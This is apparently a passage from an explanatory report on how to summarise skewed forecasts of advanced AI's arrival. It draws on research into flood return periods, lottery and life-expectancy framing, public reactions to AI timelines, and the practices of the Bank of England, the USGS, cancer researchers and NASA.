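Flood experts often call a flood with a 1% annual chance a "100-year flood". The 100 years, known as the return period, is the mean wait for such a flood if the chance is 1% every year. The median wait is 69 years, and the chance of at least one flood within a century is 63%. The most likely single year for the next flood, the mode, is the coming one, because a first flood in any later year requires every year before it to pass without one.

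*The Effects of “Time” and “Probability” Formats on Risk Perception and Decision‐Making* (2026) compares return periods, such as "once in N years", with annual probabilities for typhoons, healthcare, dangerous jobs and investments. When the probability was extremely low, people who saw a return period perceived less risk and were less inclined to protect themselves than people who saw a probability. When it was moderately low, the effect reversed, and the return period made the risk seem greater. Near 50%, the format made little difference. The paper suggests that communicators choose a format partly by their "intended persuasive purpose". The reversal is a problem for someone who only wants to inform, because neither format is neutral.

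A similar reversal occurs when the uncertain event is a prize. In *Probability or time*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 122 people to choose between imaginary monthly lotteries, one with a better chance of winning and a riskier one with a bigger prize. Each person saw 35 pairs of lotteries twice, once with monthly probabilities and once with average waiting times. When the chances of winning were low, the odds of someone choosing the riskier lottery were about a fifth as high with waiting times as with probabilities. When the chances were high, the odds were about three times as high with waiting times. The effect changed direction when the riskier lottery's chance of winning was between about 2% and 3% a month. These opposite effects nearly cancelled out overall, with people choosing the riskier lottery 29% of the time when they saw probabilities and 28% of the time when they saw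 waiting times.

Wei and colleagues argue that people compare the printed numbers without paying enough attention to their units. Chances of 0.1% and 0.5% a month look almost the same, but the equivalent waits of 1,000 and 200 months look very different, so people who see the waits prefer the safer lottery. Chances of 10% and 50% a month look far apart, while the equivalent waits of 10 and 2 months look close together. In a second experiment, 136 participants also rated whether the difference in risk or the difference in prizes seemed larger. The ratings shifted with the format as the theory predicts, and they statistically accounted for much of the format's effect on choices.

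A third experiment, with 221 people, used more realistic choices and found moderate effects of about 0.4 standard deviations. In one scenario, people chose between lotteries for a car licence plate with monthly chances of 0.47% and 13.98%, and those who saw average waits leaned more towards the one with the higher chance. In the other scenario, the prize was a free house, and the published wording gave the average wait for a 4% monthly chance as "about 1 year and 1 month" when it is actually 25 months. This error made the riskier lottery look almost twice as quick as it was, which could by itself explain why people who saw waits liked it more. The first two experiments don't depend on this scenario.

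The point at which the effect changes direction is unlikely to be the same for AI. A 2.5% chance per month is the same as 26% per year, so if people respond to the printed numbers, changing months to years could move that point. The lotteries also involved gains, which people often treat differently from losses. Because translating a probability into a time can change a decision in either direction, a test with one forecast would not settle how people respond to others.

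### When people think a flood is due

A return period can also make people expect an event on schedule. The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes two experiments in which Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn showed 243 students a diagram of flood levels on an imaginary creek. One group saw return periods, such as a 10-year flood, a second saw the matching annual chances, such as 10%, and a third saw only the letters A, B and C. Within each group, half the students learned that a flood of the stated size had happened last year, and half that the last one was ten years ago. Everyone then marked, on a line without numbers, how likely another flood was to happen soon.

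If the annual chance of a flood is constant, the date of the last flood should make no difference. But students who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if there had not been one for ten years, as though it were due. Students who saw only letters made the opposite mistake and thought a flood was more likely if there had just been one. The date had the least effect on students who saw percentages, who still tended to overestimate the risk, but by less than the other groups.

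Grounds and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 803 people and without the diagram. They found the same pattern, and people who saw return periods believed even more strongly that a flood was due. The percentage format conveyed the risk more accurately without making people much less concerned. Both experiments used imaginary places, and participants had no homes or money at stake.

People can also draw the opposite conclusion when a stated period ends. In the fifth insurance experiment, purchases fell noticeably just after round 5 among people who had seen a five-year probability, and just after round 10 among those who had seen a ten-year one. Some participants apparently thought the danger had passed, even though their chance of a flood was 1% in every round. The experimenters noticed this pattern in the results but had not planned to test for it. It suggests that people who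 are given a cumulative probability can still treat the end of the period as a turning point.

For AI, however, the belief that arrival is "due" can be correct. On the example curve, the hazard rises until 2032, so a person who becomes more worried with each year of waiting would be right until then and wrong afterwards. An experiment on floods can't show whether people would notice this change, because the correct answer there is always that the risk has stayed the same.

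### Living to an age and dying by it

A person's death is more like the arrival of AI than a flood is, because it happens once, on an unknown date. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues asked some people for the chance that they would live to various ages and others for the chance that they would die by those ages. For any age, the two chances should add up to 100%. But across three studies with 2,300 people, estimated life expectancy was 7.4 to 9.2 years longer when the questions were about living rather than dying.

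This may be partly because the wording affects what people think about. The Russell Sage Foundation, which funded the research, describes one of the experiments in *Life Expectancy Predictions*. Participants listed their thoughts while estimating their chance of being either alive or dead at 85, and later classified each thought. Those asked about being alive had more thoughts about living and fewer about dying, and their thoughts were more positive. More positive thoughts went with higher estimates of survival.

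Comerford and Robinson (2017) explain in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* that small errors in choosing a percentage could also produce a gap. Suppose someone feels that they have a 15% chance of living to 90, but always reports probabilities five points too high. If asked about living to 90, they say 20%. If asked about dying by 90, they say 90% instead of 85%, which implies a 10% chance of living to 90, ten points lower than their other answer.

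Comerford and Robinson then tested whether the effect depends on asking for probabilities. They analysed answers from 417 of the people they recruited online in the UK. Half gave probabilities for ages 65, 75, 85 and 95, and the researchers fitted a curve to these and took its median. The other half named one age. Within each half, some people answered about living to an age and others about dying by it.

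Asking about dying rather than living shortened the estimated lifespan by six or seven years when people gave probabilities, much as Payne and colleagues had found, but lengthened it by three years when they gave a single age. To check this reversal, Comerford and Robinson surveyed a representative sample of 2,096 British adults and asked about half of them one of the two relevant questions. On average, people asked what age they would die by answered 83.5, and those asked what age they would live to answered 81.7. This gap of 1.8 years is statistically significant, but the wording explained less than 1% of the variation in answers.

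Nobody knows why the effect reverses. A reviewer suggested to Comerford and Robinson that people may set a stricter standard for ages they include than for ages they rule out. Someone unsure about reaching 85 might not count it as an age they will live to, but might also be unwilling to rule it out when naming an age they will die by. If the reviewer is right, the same person could give different answers to "When will we have AGI by?" and "How long will we go without AGI?", though no one has tried this comparison.

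The experiment also shows that many people find it hard to give a set of probabilities. Of the 220 people who had to, 28 gave answers that made them more likely to be alive at an older age than at a younger one, which is impossible. Twenty-four of those 28 had been asked about dying. The researchers had to exclude all 28, which could have affected the size of the gap.

People who give a 50% chance don't always mean that two outcomes are equally likely. In a large American survey in 2006, 23% of the people who answered a question about living to 75 gave a 50% chance. When interviewers followed up, only 37% of that group said they thought dying before 75 and dying after it were equally likely. Others may have meant that they had no idea. AI forecasts are usually summarized by the date by which advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and readers might also take that 50% to mean that the forecaster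 has no idea. However, this survey tested how people report probabilities rather than how they interpret them.

Among people asked about dying, the lifespan implied by people's probabilities was nine years shorter than the one given by those who named an age. AI researchers instead give later arrival dates for advanced AI when surveys ask for probabilities, so asking for probabilities doesn't push every estimate in the same direction.

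Life expectancy is still an imperfect comparison, because death is certain and AGI may never arrive. People estimating how long they will live can also use life tables and the ages their relatives reached, and they have strong feelings about the answer. People have less evidence about when AI will arrive, so their estimates might be even more sensitive to wording, but that is a guess.

The same date can feel nearer or further away depending on how it is written. Sirwani, Sokolova and Shu, in *When ‘year’ feels near*, used whiskey auctions and seven experiments to show that an interval feels longer when written as a length, such as "10 years", than as a calendar year, such as "2015". By that finding, AI arriving "in eight years" should feel further away than AI arriving "in 2035". But lengths don't always feel longer. *Temporal Frames of Life Expectancy*, by Faro, Tetik and colleagues (2025),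 found that "34 more years" of life feels shorter than living "until the age of 84". Anyone who compares a median with a mode in an experiment should write both in the same format, or the effect of the format could be mistaken for a difference between the summaries.

### Telling people when AI will arrive

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on how the public responds to different dates for AI. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would lead to job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the control group read no timeline. Earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Taken together, the three groups given a date were more concerned about technological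 unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey took place in March 2024 and also asked participants to estimate when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs. The dates they had read had little effect on these estimates. Only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. That is possible, but finding a significant difference for 2060 and not for 2026 does not show that the 2060 group was more worried than the 2026 group.

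The experiment had enough people to detect large effects but not small ones. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points, but could easily miss one of three or four. The result may also be out of date, because AI has advanced a great deal since March 2024 and people might now take an early date more seriously.

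Still, if moving the date by 34 years hardly affected what Americans wanted from their government, moving it by the two years between the mode and the median of Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast probably wouldn't either. This weakens both the worry that reporting the earlier number will by itself alarm the public into supporting drastic policies and the hope that an early date will persuade people to prepare.

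Menon and Zhang didn't test whether people understand what a date means. Each group read about a different forecast, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to different summaries of the same forecast. Participants also weren't setting government policy or deciding whether to start a five-year project. An official with a budget could mistake a forecast's mode for a deadline even if the general public ignores it.

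### Why one arrival is different

In the flood experiments, one number describes the whole risk. A reader who knows that the annual chance is 1% can calculate the chance over 30 years, and vice versa. A forecast of AI's arrival needs several numbers because the annual chance changes over time. On the example curve, the chance of arrival within five years is 32%. A reader who assumed a constant annual risk would calculate a 7.4% chance of arrival in 2027, but the chance on the curve is 1.9%.

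Evidence that cumulative probabilities encourage people to buy flood insurance doesn't show that they would help people understand an AI forecast. Someone who sees "50% by 2035" still has to guess how the other 50% is spread over later dates. None of these experiments asked participants to work out the shape of a skewed distribution, which is the main information missing from a single AI arrival date.

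The stakes and the source of the numbers also differed from those in AI forecasting. Participants in the insurance experiments were given a probability they had little reason to doubt, and they could protect themselves completely for a known price. People who read about AI see experts disagree by decades, and often no one can say how well a safeguard would work. They may trust a precise probability less, and the experiments on floods and lotteries were not designed to detect that.

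People also get different feedback on the two kinds of forecast. Floods recur, so people can compare a 1% forecast with what happens across many years and places. Advanced AI arrives only once, so people's reactions when a named year passes without it are especially important.

Toby Ord's claim that readers treat a forecast's most likely year as its deadline fits some of these results. People who saw a 10-year return period expected a flood after about ten years, but they were estimating the chance of another flood. Some people in the insurance experiment relaxed when a stated period ended. Neither result shows that people would call a forecast wrong, or trust the forecaster less, because its most likely year had passed.

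Researchers could directly test which summary gives people the best idea of the tail without waiting until the 2030s. They could design a game in which an invented project finishes in a random round. Each round would stand for a year, and the finishing round would follow the same skewed distribution as the example curve. One group would see only the mode (the end of round 3), and another only the median (the end of round 8). A third group would see the chances of finishing within 3, 8 and 20 rounds, which are 16%, 50% and 82%. Before the game starts, everyone would estimate the chance that the project takes more than 20 rounds.

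The researchers could then stop some games after round 3 and others after round 8, always with the project unfinished. They would ask participants whether the forecast had been wrong, how much they trusted the forecaster, and how likely the project was to finish in the next round. If Ord is right, many people would already call the forecast wrong after round 3, although it gave an 84% chance that the project would still be unfinished then. After round 8, the correct chance of finishing in the next round is 9.4%. Much higher answers would mean that people thought the project was due to finish, and much lower answers would mean that they had given up on it.

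## How other fields summarise skewed forecasts

Central bankers, seismologists, cancer doctors and project managers have published summaries of skewed distributions for decades, and each group chose a different number. The Bank of England centred its inflation forecasts on the mode. The US Geological Survey (USGS) reports the chance of a large earthquake within 30 years. Cancer researchers usually lead with a median, and NASA sets budgets that have a 70% chance of being enough. Each number suits some decisions better than others, and several led to problems when people used them for decisions they didn't suit.

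### Inflation: the mode, with the mean beside it

The Bank of England aims to keep inflation at 2% by setting interest rates. A change in rates takes a year or two to have most of its effect, so the Bank has to forecast inflation at least that far ahead. Its 1998 paper *The Inflation Report projections* describes a forecast built around "a central, most probable value". The Bank sometimes thought that inflation was more likely to miss this value in one direction than the other, so it used a two-piece normal distribution, which can be skewed in either direction, instead of the simpler symmetrical bell curve.

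A two-piece normal joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another with the same peak. If the peak is at μ, the density at x is

f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where the spread σ is σ₁ below the peak and σ₂ above it, and A = √(2/π) / (σ₁ + σ₂) makes the total probability 100%. The mode is μ. The mean is μ + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁), which is the mode plus about 0.8 times the difference between the two spreads. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could therefore change its view of the risks without changing its most likely path for inflation.

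The Bank also published the median and the mean. In February 2011, the mode for inflation two years ahead was 1.62% and the mean was 2.02%, according to figures reported by ForexLive, a financial news site. The modal path fell below the 2% target in the third quarter of 2012 and stayed there until the forecast ended in early 2014, while the mean never fell below the target. The mode therefore gave readers a reason to keep interest rates low that the mean did not.

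Spreads of 1.25 and 1.75 percentage points, chosen here for illustration, reproduce that gap. The median is then 1.94% and the chance of inflation above the target is 48%, so it would not have been safe to read the forecast as either "below target" or "above target". Inflation was about 2.8% in that quarter, and the chance of it being at least that high was 29% on this curve.

Economists often assume that the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss. On that assumption, the committee should steer the mean of its forecast towards 2%, not the mode, because the mean minimises squared error. The mode is easier to explain, though, because the committee can give a single account of what it expects and then add the main risks. *AI 2027* builds its story around a most likely year for a similar reason.

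Publishing both numbers can also help a divided committee reach a compromise. In August 2024, when the Bank cut interest rates, the mode was 1.7% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead, and the mean was 0.3 points higher each time. MNI's market analysts guessed in *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication* (2024) that the members had struggled to agree, and that those who voted for the cut had secured the low modal forecasts. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a skew reflects evidence or a compromise between members.

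By then the Bank had promised to change its methods. After inflation passed 11% in 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* reports that Bernanke told the Bank to stop publishing a modal path with a band of probabilities around it. He thought the band had weak conceptual foundations and received little public attention. The Bank accepted all twelve recommendations. King's College London's *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process* lists them, and several concern software, staff and economic models.

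The review led the Bank to make more use of scenarios, not to replace the mode with the median or mean. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from people who follow the Bank closely, and list greater use of scenarios and less emphasis on the central forecast among the main themes. In late 2024 the committee began to discuss three cases for how long high inflation would persist, and in May 2025 the Bank published two alternative scenarios beside its central forecast. Scenarios can show why a forecast is skewed, which a gap between two summary numbers can't. But without probabilities, they don't show how likely each outcome is, which is also a drawback of the official AI scenarios for 2030.

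### Earthquakes: the chance within 30 years

ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the USGS now gives a 74% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region within 30 years, up from 72% in its 2014 forecast. The chance rose because no such earthquake had struck since then and stress had kept building in the faults. The Inertia adds that the USGS recalculated the odds at the San Francisco Chronicle's request, and that the San Andreas fault had the largest increase, from 21.9% to 25.5%.

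The USGS could have reported an average wait instead. Its *Earthquake Probabilities in the San Francisco Bay Region* (1999) estimates that large ruptures recur every 212 to 220 years on average on each of four segments of the San Andreas fault. If the risk were the same every year, an average wait of 216 years would give a 13% chance of a rupture within 30 years. A homeowner told only the average might think there is nothing to worry about.

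According to the 1999 report, 30 years is long enough for a meaningful forecast of events that recur every century or more, and short enough to guide decisions such as whether to strengthen a house or change a building code. USGS's *New Long-Term Earthquake Forecast for California* (2015) gives the usual length of a mortgage, 30 years, as the reason. The choice of period is therefore based on the needs of people who use the forecast as well as on geology.

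The scientists calculated the 1999 figure using three models of when faults rupture. The first assumes a constant risk. In the second, the risk is low just after an earthquake and rises as stress builds up again. The third also accounts for how much stress the last earthquake released. The scientists divided the probability of a rupture in the next 30 years by the probability of one at any time from now on. One calculates the hazard for AI's arrival the same way, but over a shorter period. Fifteen experts then weighted the models for each fault segment.

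Earlier working groups had used the lognormal curve, the same family as the example curve. The 1999 group replaced it with a similar curve that also works for faults whose last earthquake has no known date. The two curves have nearly the same shape except at waits much longer than average. AI forecasters face the same difficulty, since several curves can fit their beliefs about the next decade but give different probabilities for the 2060s.

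The estimate has been fairly stable. It was 67% in 1990 and 70% in 1999, and USGS's *2008 Bay Area Earthquake Probabilities* (2008) gives 63%, up from 62% in the previous revision. This stability is partly the result of offsetting changes. The 1999 group raised the total by adding five faults, but lowered it by accounting for the stress that the great earthquake of 1906 had relieved across the region.

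The 1999 forecast covered a fixed period, and the USGS announced it in a public fact sheet titled *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999). No such earthquake had happened by December 2026. At a constant risk, a 70% chance over 30 years leaves a 34% chance of no major earthquake in the first 27, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against the forecast. If the new 74% chance is also spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of a major earthquake before 2030 is now only about 13%. A resident who remembers the old deadline may relax just as the 30-year chance reaches its highest published value, a mistake that a rolling deadline avoids.

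Seismologists have also tried naming a date. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, in central California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. According to a USGS review of the experiment, scientists predicted in 1985 that the next one would come around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would come by the end of 1992, but it came in 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the prediction was wrong about the earthquake's character as well as its timing. The error in the central date was not serious, but the 95% was much too confident for a pattern based on six earthquakes.

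### What builders and insurers use instead

American building codes start from maps of how strongly the ground may shake, not from the 30-year chance of a large earthquake. The maps, described in USGS's *United States National Seismic Hazard Maps* (2008), show the level of shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a typical lifetime for a building. That level is the 98th percentile of the strongest shaking the building will experience in those 50 years. An engineer fixes the probability and reads off the shaking, just as one can fix a probability on an AI forecast and read off a date.

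Engineers settled on that percentile partly by trial. According to USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?*, a 10% chance in 50 years gave values close to those that Californian engineers already used in the 1970s. But in the eastern United States, where damaging earthquakes are rarer, it gave values too low to make buildings strong enough to withstand one. The maps don't account for how long ago the last earthquake happened. According to the 2008 fact sheet, a long-term average is more suitable for a structure that will stand for decades, and maps that do account for the last earthquake are research tools.

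An insurer needs at least two summaries of its possible losses, the mean and a high percentile. It needs the mean because premiums have to cover the average loss, including the rare disasters that account for much of it. It uses the high percentile to decide how much money to have available after a disaster. Pomeroy explains in *Use of catastrophe models by California Earthquake Authority* that the authority, a large home insurer, uses computer models for both purposes because there are too few past earthquakes to work from. If claims exceed the authority's funds, the law allows it to pay only a share of each claim or to pay in instalments.

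The headline probability can even move in the opposite direction from the risk that matters. In 2015 the USGS and its partners lowered their estimate of how often earthquakes of around magnitude 6.7 strike California, from one every 4.8 years to one every 6.3. They also raised the estimated chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within 30 years from 4.7% to 7%, because the new model allowed several faults to rupture together. Field, Biasi and colleagues (2015), in *Long‐term time‐dependent probabilities for the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, warn that the probability of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake may be a poor guide to other measures of hazard or loss. Similarly, the chance of "AGI by 2030" may be a poor guide to the chance of a particular harm.

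### Cancer survival: medians, fixed times and restricted means

Median survival is the time by which half of a group of patients have died. Cancer researchers prefer it to the mean partly because most trials end while some patients are still alive, and they can't calculate the mean without knowing how long those patients will live. The median requires only that half have died. It suits AI forecasts for a similar reason, since a chance that AI never arrives makes the mean infinite but usually leaves the median finite.

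Gould died of a different cancer at 60, 20 years after a diagnosis with a median survival of eight months, according to The Society Pages, a sociology site. The site adds that survival with his disease skews right partly because doctors diagnose many patients only around the time of death, so many recorded survival times are near zero.

Gould survived for twenty years, thirty times the median. On a lognormal curve with a spread of 1, only about one patient in 3,000 would live that long. Either the true curve had a heavier tail, or the published curve was the wrong one for him. Gould had noticed the second possibility, since a distribution applies only to the circumstances it came from and he was receiving an experimental treatment. Similarly, an AI forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown applies only if no such slowdown happens.

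Survival at a fixed time, such as five years, is the share of patients still alive then, or one minus the cumulative probability of death. Statisticians use it when treatment cures most patients, because fewer than half may die during the study, leaving no median survival time to report. It also suits a patient who wants to know the chance of being alive for a particular event.

Five-year survival rates can mislead because they count from diagnosis. Suppose a person will die of cancer at 70 regardless of treatment. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, they don't count as a five-year survivor, but if screening finds the cancer at 63, they do, even though they live no longer. Statisticians call this lead-time bias, and they check screening programmes against death rates in the whole population instead. Comparing AI forecasts also requires a common starting point, because "within ten years"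 meant by 2033 in a 2023 survey and means by 2036 now.

Restricted mean survival time is the average time lived up to a chosen horizon, with everyone who survives past the horizon counted as having lived exactly that long. If S(t) is the chance of surviving beyond time t and h is the horizon, it is the area under the survival curve from 0 to h:

RMST(h) = ∫₀ʰ S(t) dt.

Statisticians often prefer the restricted mean, which is the average survival time up to a chosen horizon, when a treatment's effect changes over time. Some immunotherapies, for example, do little in the first months but greatly prolong a minority of lives. The median may then hardly move, and a ratio of death rates that assumes a constant effect would mislead. The restricted mean includes the extra time survived up to the horizon and is expressed in months. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the horizon, preferably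 before seeing the results.

Planners already use the restricted mean for AI, though not by that name. In the master's degree example, someone starting work now could expect 7.00 years of work before AI arrives, out of the next ten, and that figure is a restricted mean. The next table gives the restricted mean for all three curves with a median of January 2035.

| | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1 | Spread 1.5 |
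|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Average time before AI, out of the next 10 years | 7.6 years | 7.0 years | 6.6 years |
| Average time before AI, out of the next 30 years | 9.0 years | 11.1 years | 12.3 years |

Greater uncertainty reduces the average time available before advanced AI arrives if only the next ten years are counted, but increases it if thirty are counted. The average can still be calculated when the forecast includes a chance that advanced AI never arrives. If that chance is 10%, the ten-year figure on the example curve rises from 7.0 to 7.3 years.

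### Best, typical and worst cases

A single number may not help a patient who asks "how long have I got?" The Australian oncologists Belinda Kiely and Martin Stockler, with colleagues, looked for a simple way to describe the whole survival curve. In trials of chemotherapy for advanced breast cancer, they found that multiples of the median survival time gave good estimates of the other percentiles. About a tenth of patients died within a quarter of the median, about half lived between half and double the median, and about a tenth lived at least three times as long as the median. A doctor can use these multiples to give a worst case, a typical range and a best case. When they later surveyed people with experience of cancer, most preferred the three cases to a median alone.

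The example curve follows these multiples closely, as any lognormal curve with a spread near 1 would.

| | Multiple of the median wait | Date from the rule | Date on the example curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest tenth ends | ¼ | January 2029 | March 2029 |
| Middle half begins | ½ | January 2031 | January 2031 |
| Middle half ends | 2 | January 2043 | September 2042 |
| Latest tenth begins | 3 | January 2051 | October 2055 |

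The three-case format would work well for AI forecasts, but the oncologists' multiples may not. In August 2026 Eli Lifland's 90th percentile for an Automated Coder was about 13 times his median wait, so tripling the median wait would have given a date more than 30 years earlier than his 90th percentile. The oncologists could rely on their multiples because they had checked them against thousands of patients. An AI forecaster should take the three cases from their own distribution. "Best" and "worst" would also need other names, since people disagree about whether early arrival is good.

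### Budgets: a percentile above the median

The cost of a large project is skewed for the same reasons as the time it takes. A budget set at the median would be too small half the time. Running out of money partway through building a spacecraft is a bigger problem than having some left over, because managers have to delay work, keep teams waiting and take money from other projects, which is expensive.

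Since 2009, NASA's policy has been to budget its large projects at a 70% joint confidence level. Analysts simulate a project thousands of times with varying costs and delays, then choose a budget and a completion date that are both met in 70% of the simulations. If cost and schedule were unrelated, each target would need about an 84% chance of being met, because 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.70. In practice, delays raise costs, so each needs a somewhat lower chance.

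By the percentile rule, a 70th-percentile budget is right if each dollar of shortfall does about 2.3 times as much harm as each dollar of excess. The proposal to act on the 30th percentile of AI timelines implies the same ratio for planning a year too late versus a year too early. The two percentiles fall on opposite sides of the median because the harm comes from high costs for NASA and from early dates for an AI planner. NASA's policy also allows it to fund a project at a lower level, down to 50%, and hold back the difference, which makes managers less likely to spend the reserve just because they have it.

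Choosing a cautious percentile gives little protection if the distribution is wrong. In 2004 the British Department for Transport published guidance based on the record of past projects. For a rail project, planners had to add 40% to the estimated cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. On an estimate of £1 billion, correcting for the usual optimism adds £400 million, and raising the chance from 50% to 80% adds another £170 million. If an AI forecast is overconfident or puts arrival too late by a similar margin, moving from the 50th percentile to the 30th won't make up for the error.

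NASA can also spread its risk across many projects, which AI planners can't do. Suppose ten unrelated projects each cost $100 million on average, with costs that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of $30 million. Budgeting each at its 70th percentile takes about $1.16 billion in total, which has a 95% chance of covering all ten together because savings on some pay for overruns on others. AI arrives only once, so a government that is unprepared for an early arrival can't make up the loss with a late one elsewhere.

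### Outcomes to check against

If NASA's percentages are right, about seven in ten projects should finish within both their cost and schedule limits. In 2011 NASA planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in October 2018, and it launched in December 2021. One such failure is little evidence against the percentages, because a 70% level allows for three failures in ten. About forty finished projects would usually be enough to show that a supposed 70% chance is better than even. If too many fail, the agency can widen its distributions or choose a higher percentile.

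The Bank of England gets a new inflation figure every month, so its forecasts can be checked regularly. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the Bank's past probability forecasts were relatively well calibrated for inflation, though less so for economic growth. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, found that the inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite large errors in recent years. Even with monthly data, these tests are imperfect because forecasts for overlapping periods tend to be wrong together, and because the Bank changes interest rates in response to its own forecasts, which affects the outcome two years later.

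The San Francisco earthquake forecast is the most similar of the four to a forecast of AI's arrival, because the region has few large earthquakes and the first 30-year period of the 1999 forecast isn't over. *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009) calls both the 70% and its stated margin of error "shaky", and argues that standard interpretations of probability don't fit them. But seismologists can at least test parts of their model against other earthquakes. The 1999 group used 37 sequences of repeated earthquakes to estimate how irregular the waits between earthquakes are, and compared its predicted rates with the region's earthquakes since 1850.

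NASA can count how often its 70% confidence levels for spacecraft have been right. AI forecasters can't check a 70% chance of AGI by some date in the same way, because they have no record of earlier arrivals of AGI from which to learn how wide their distributions should be. They can check forecasts of benchmark scores and narrower milestones, many of which have recently underestimated the pace of progress, but nobody knows how well errors in those forecasts predict errors in the date of AGI.
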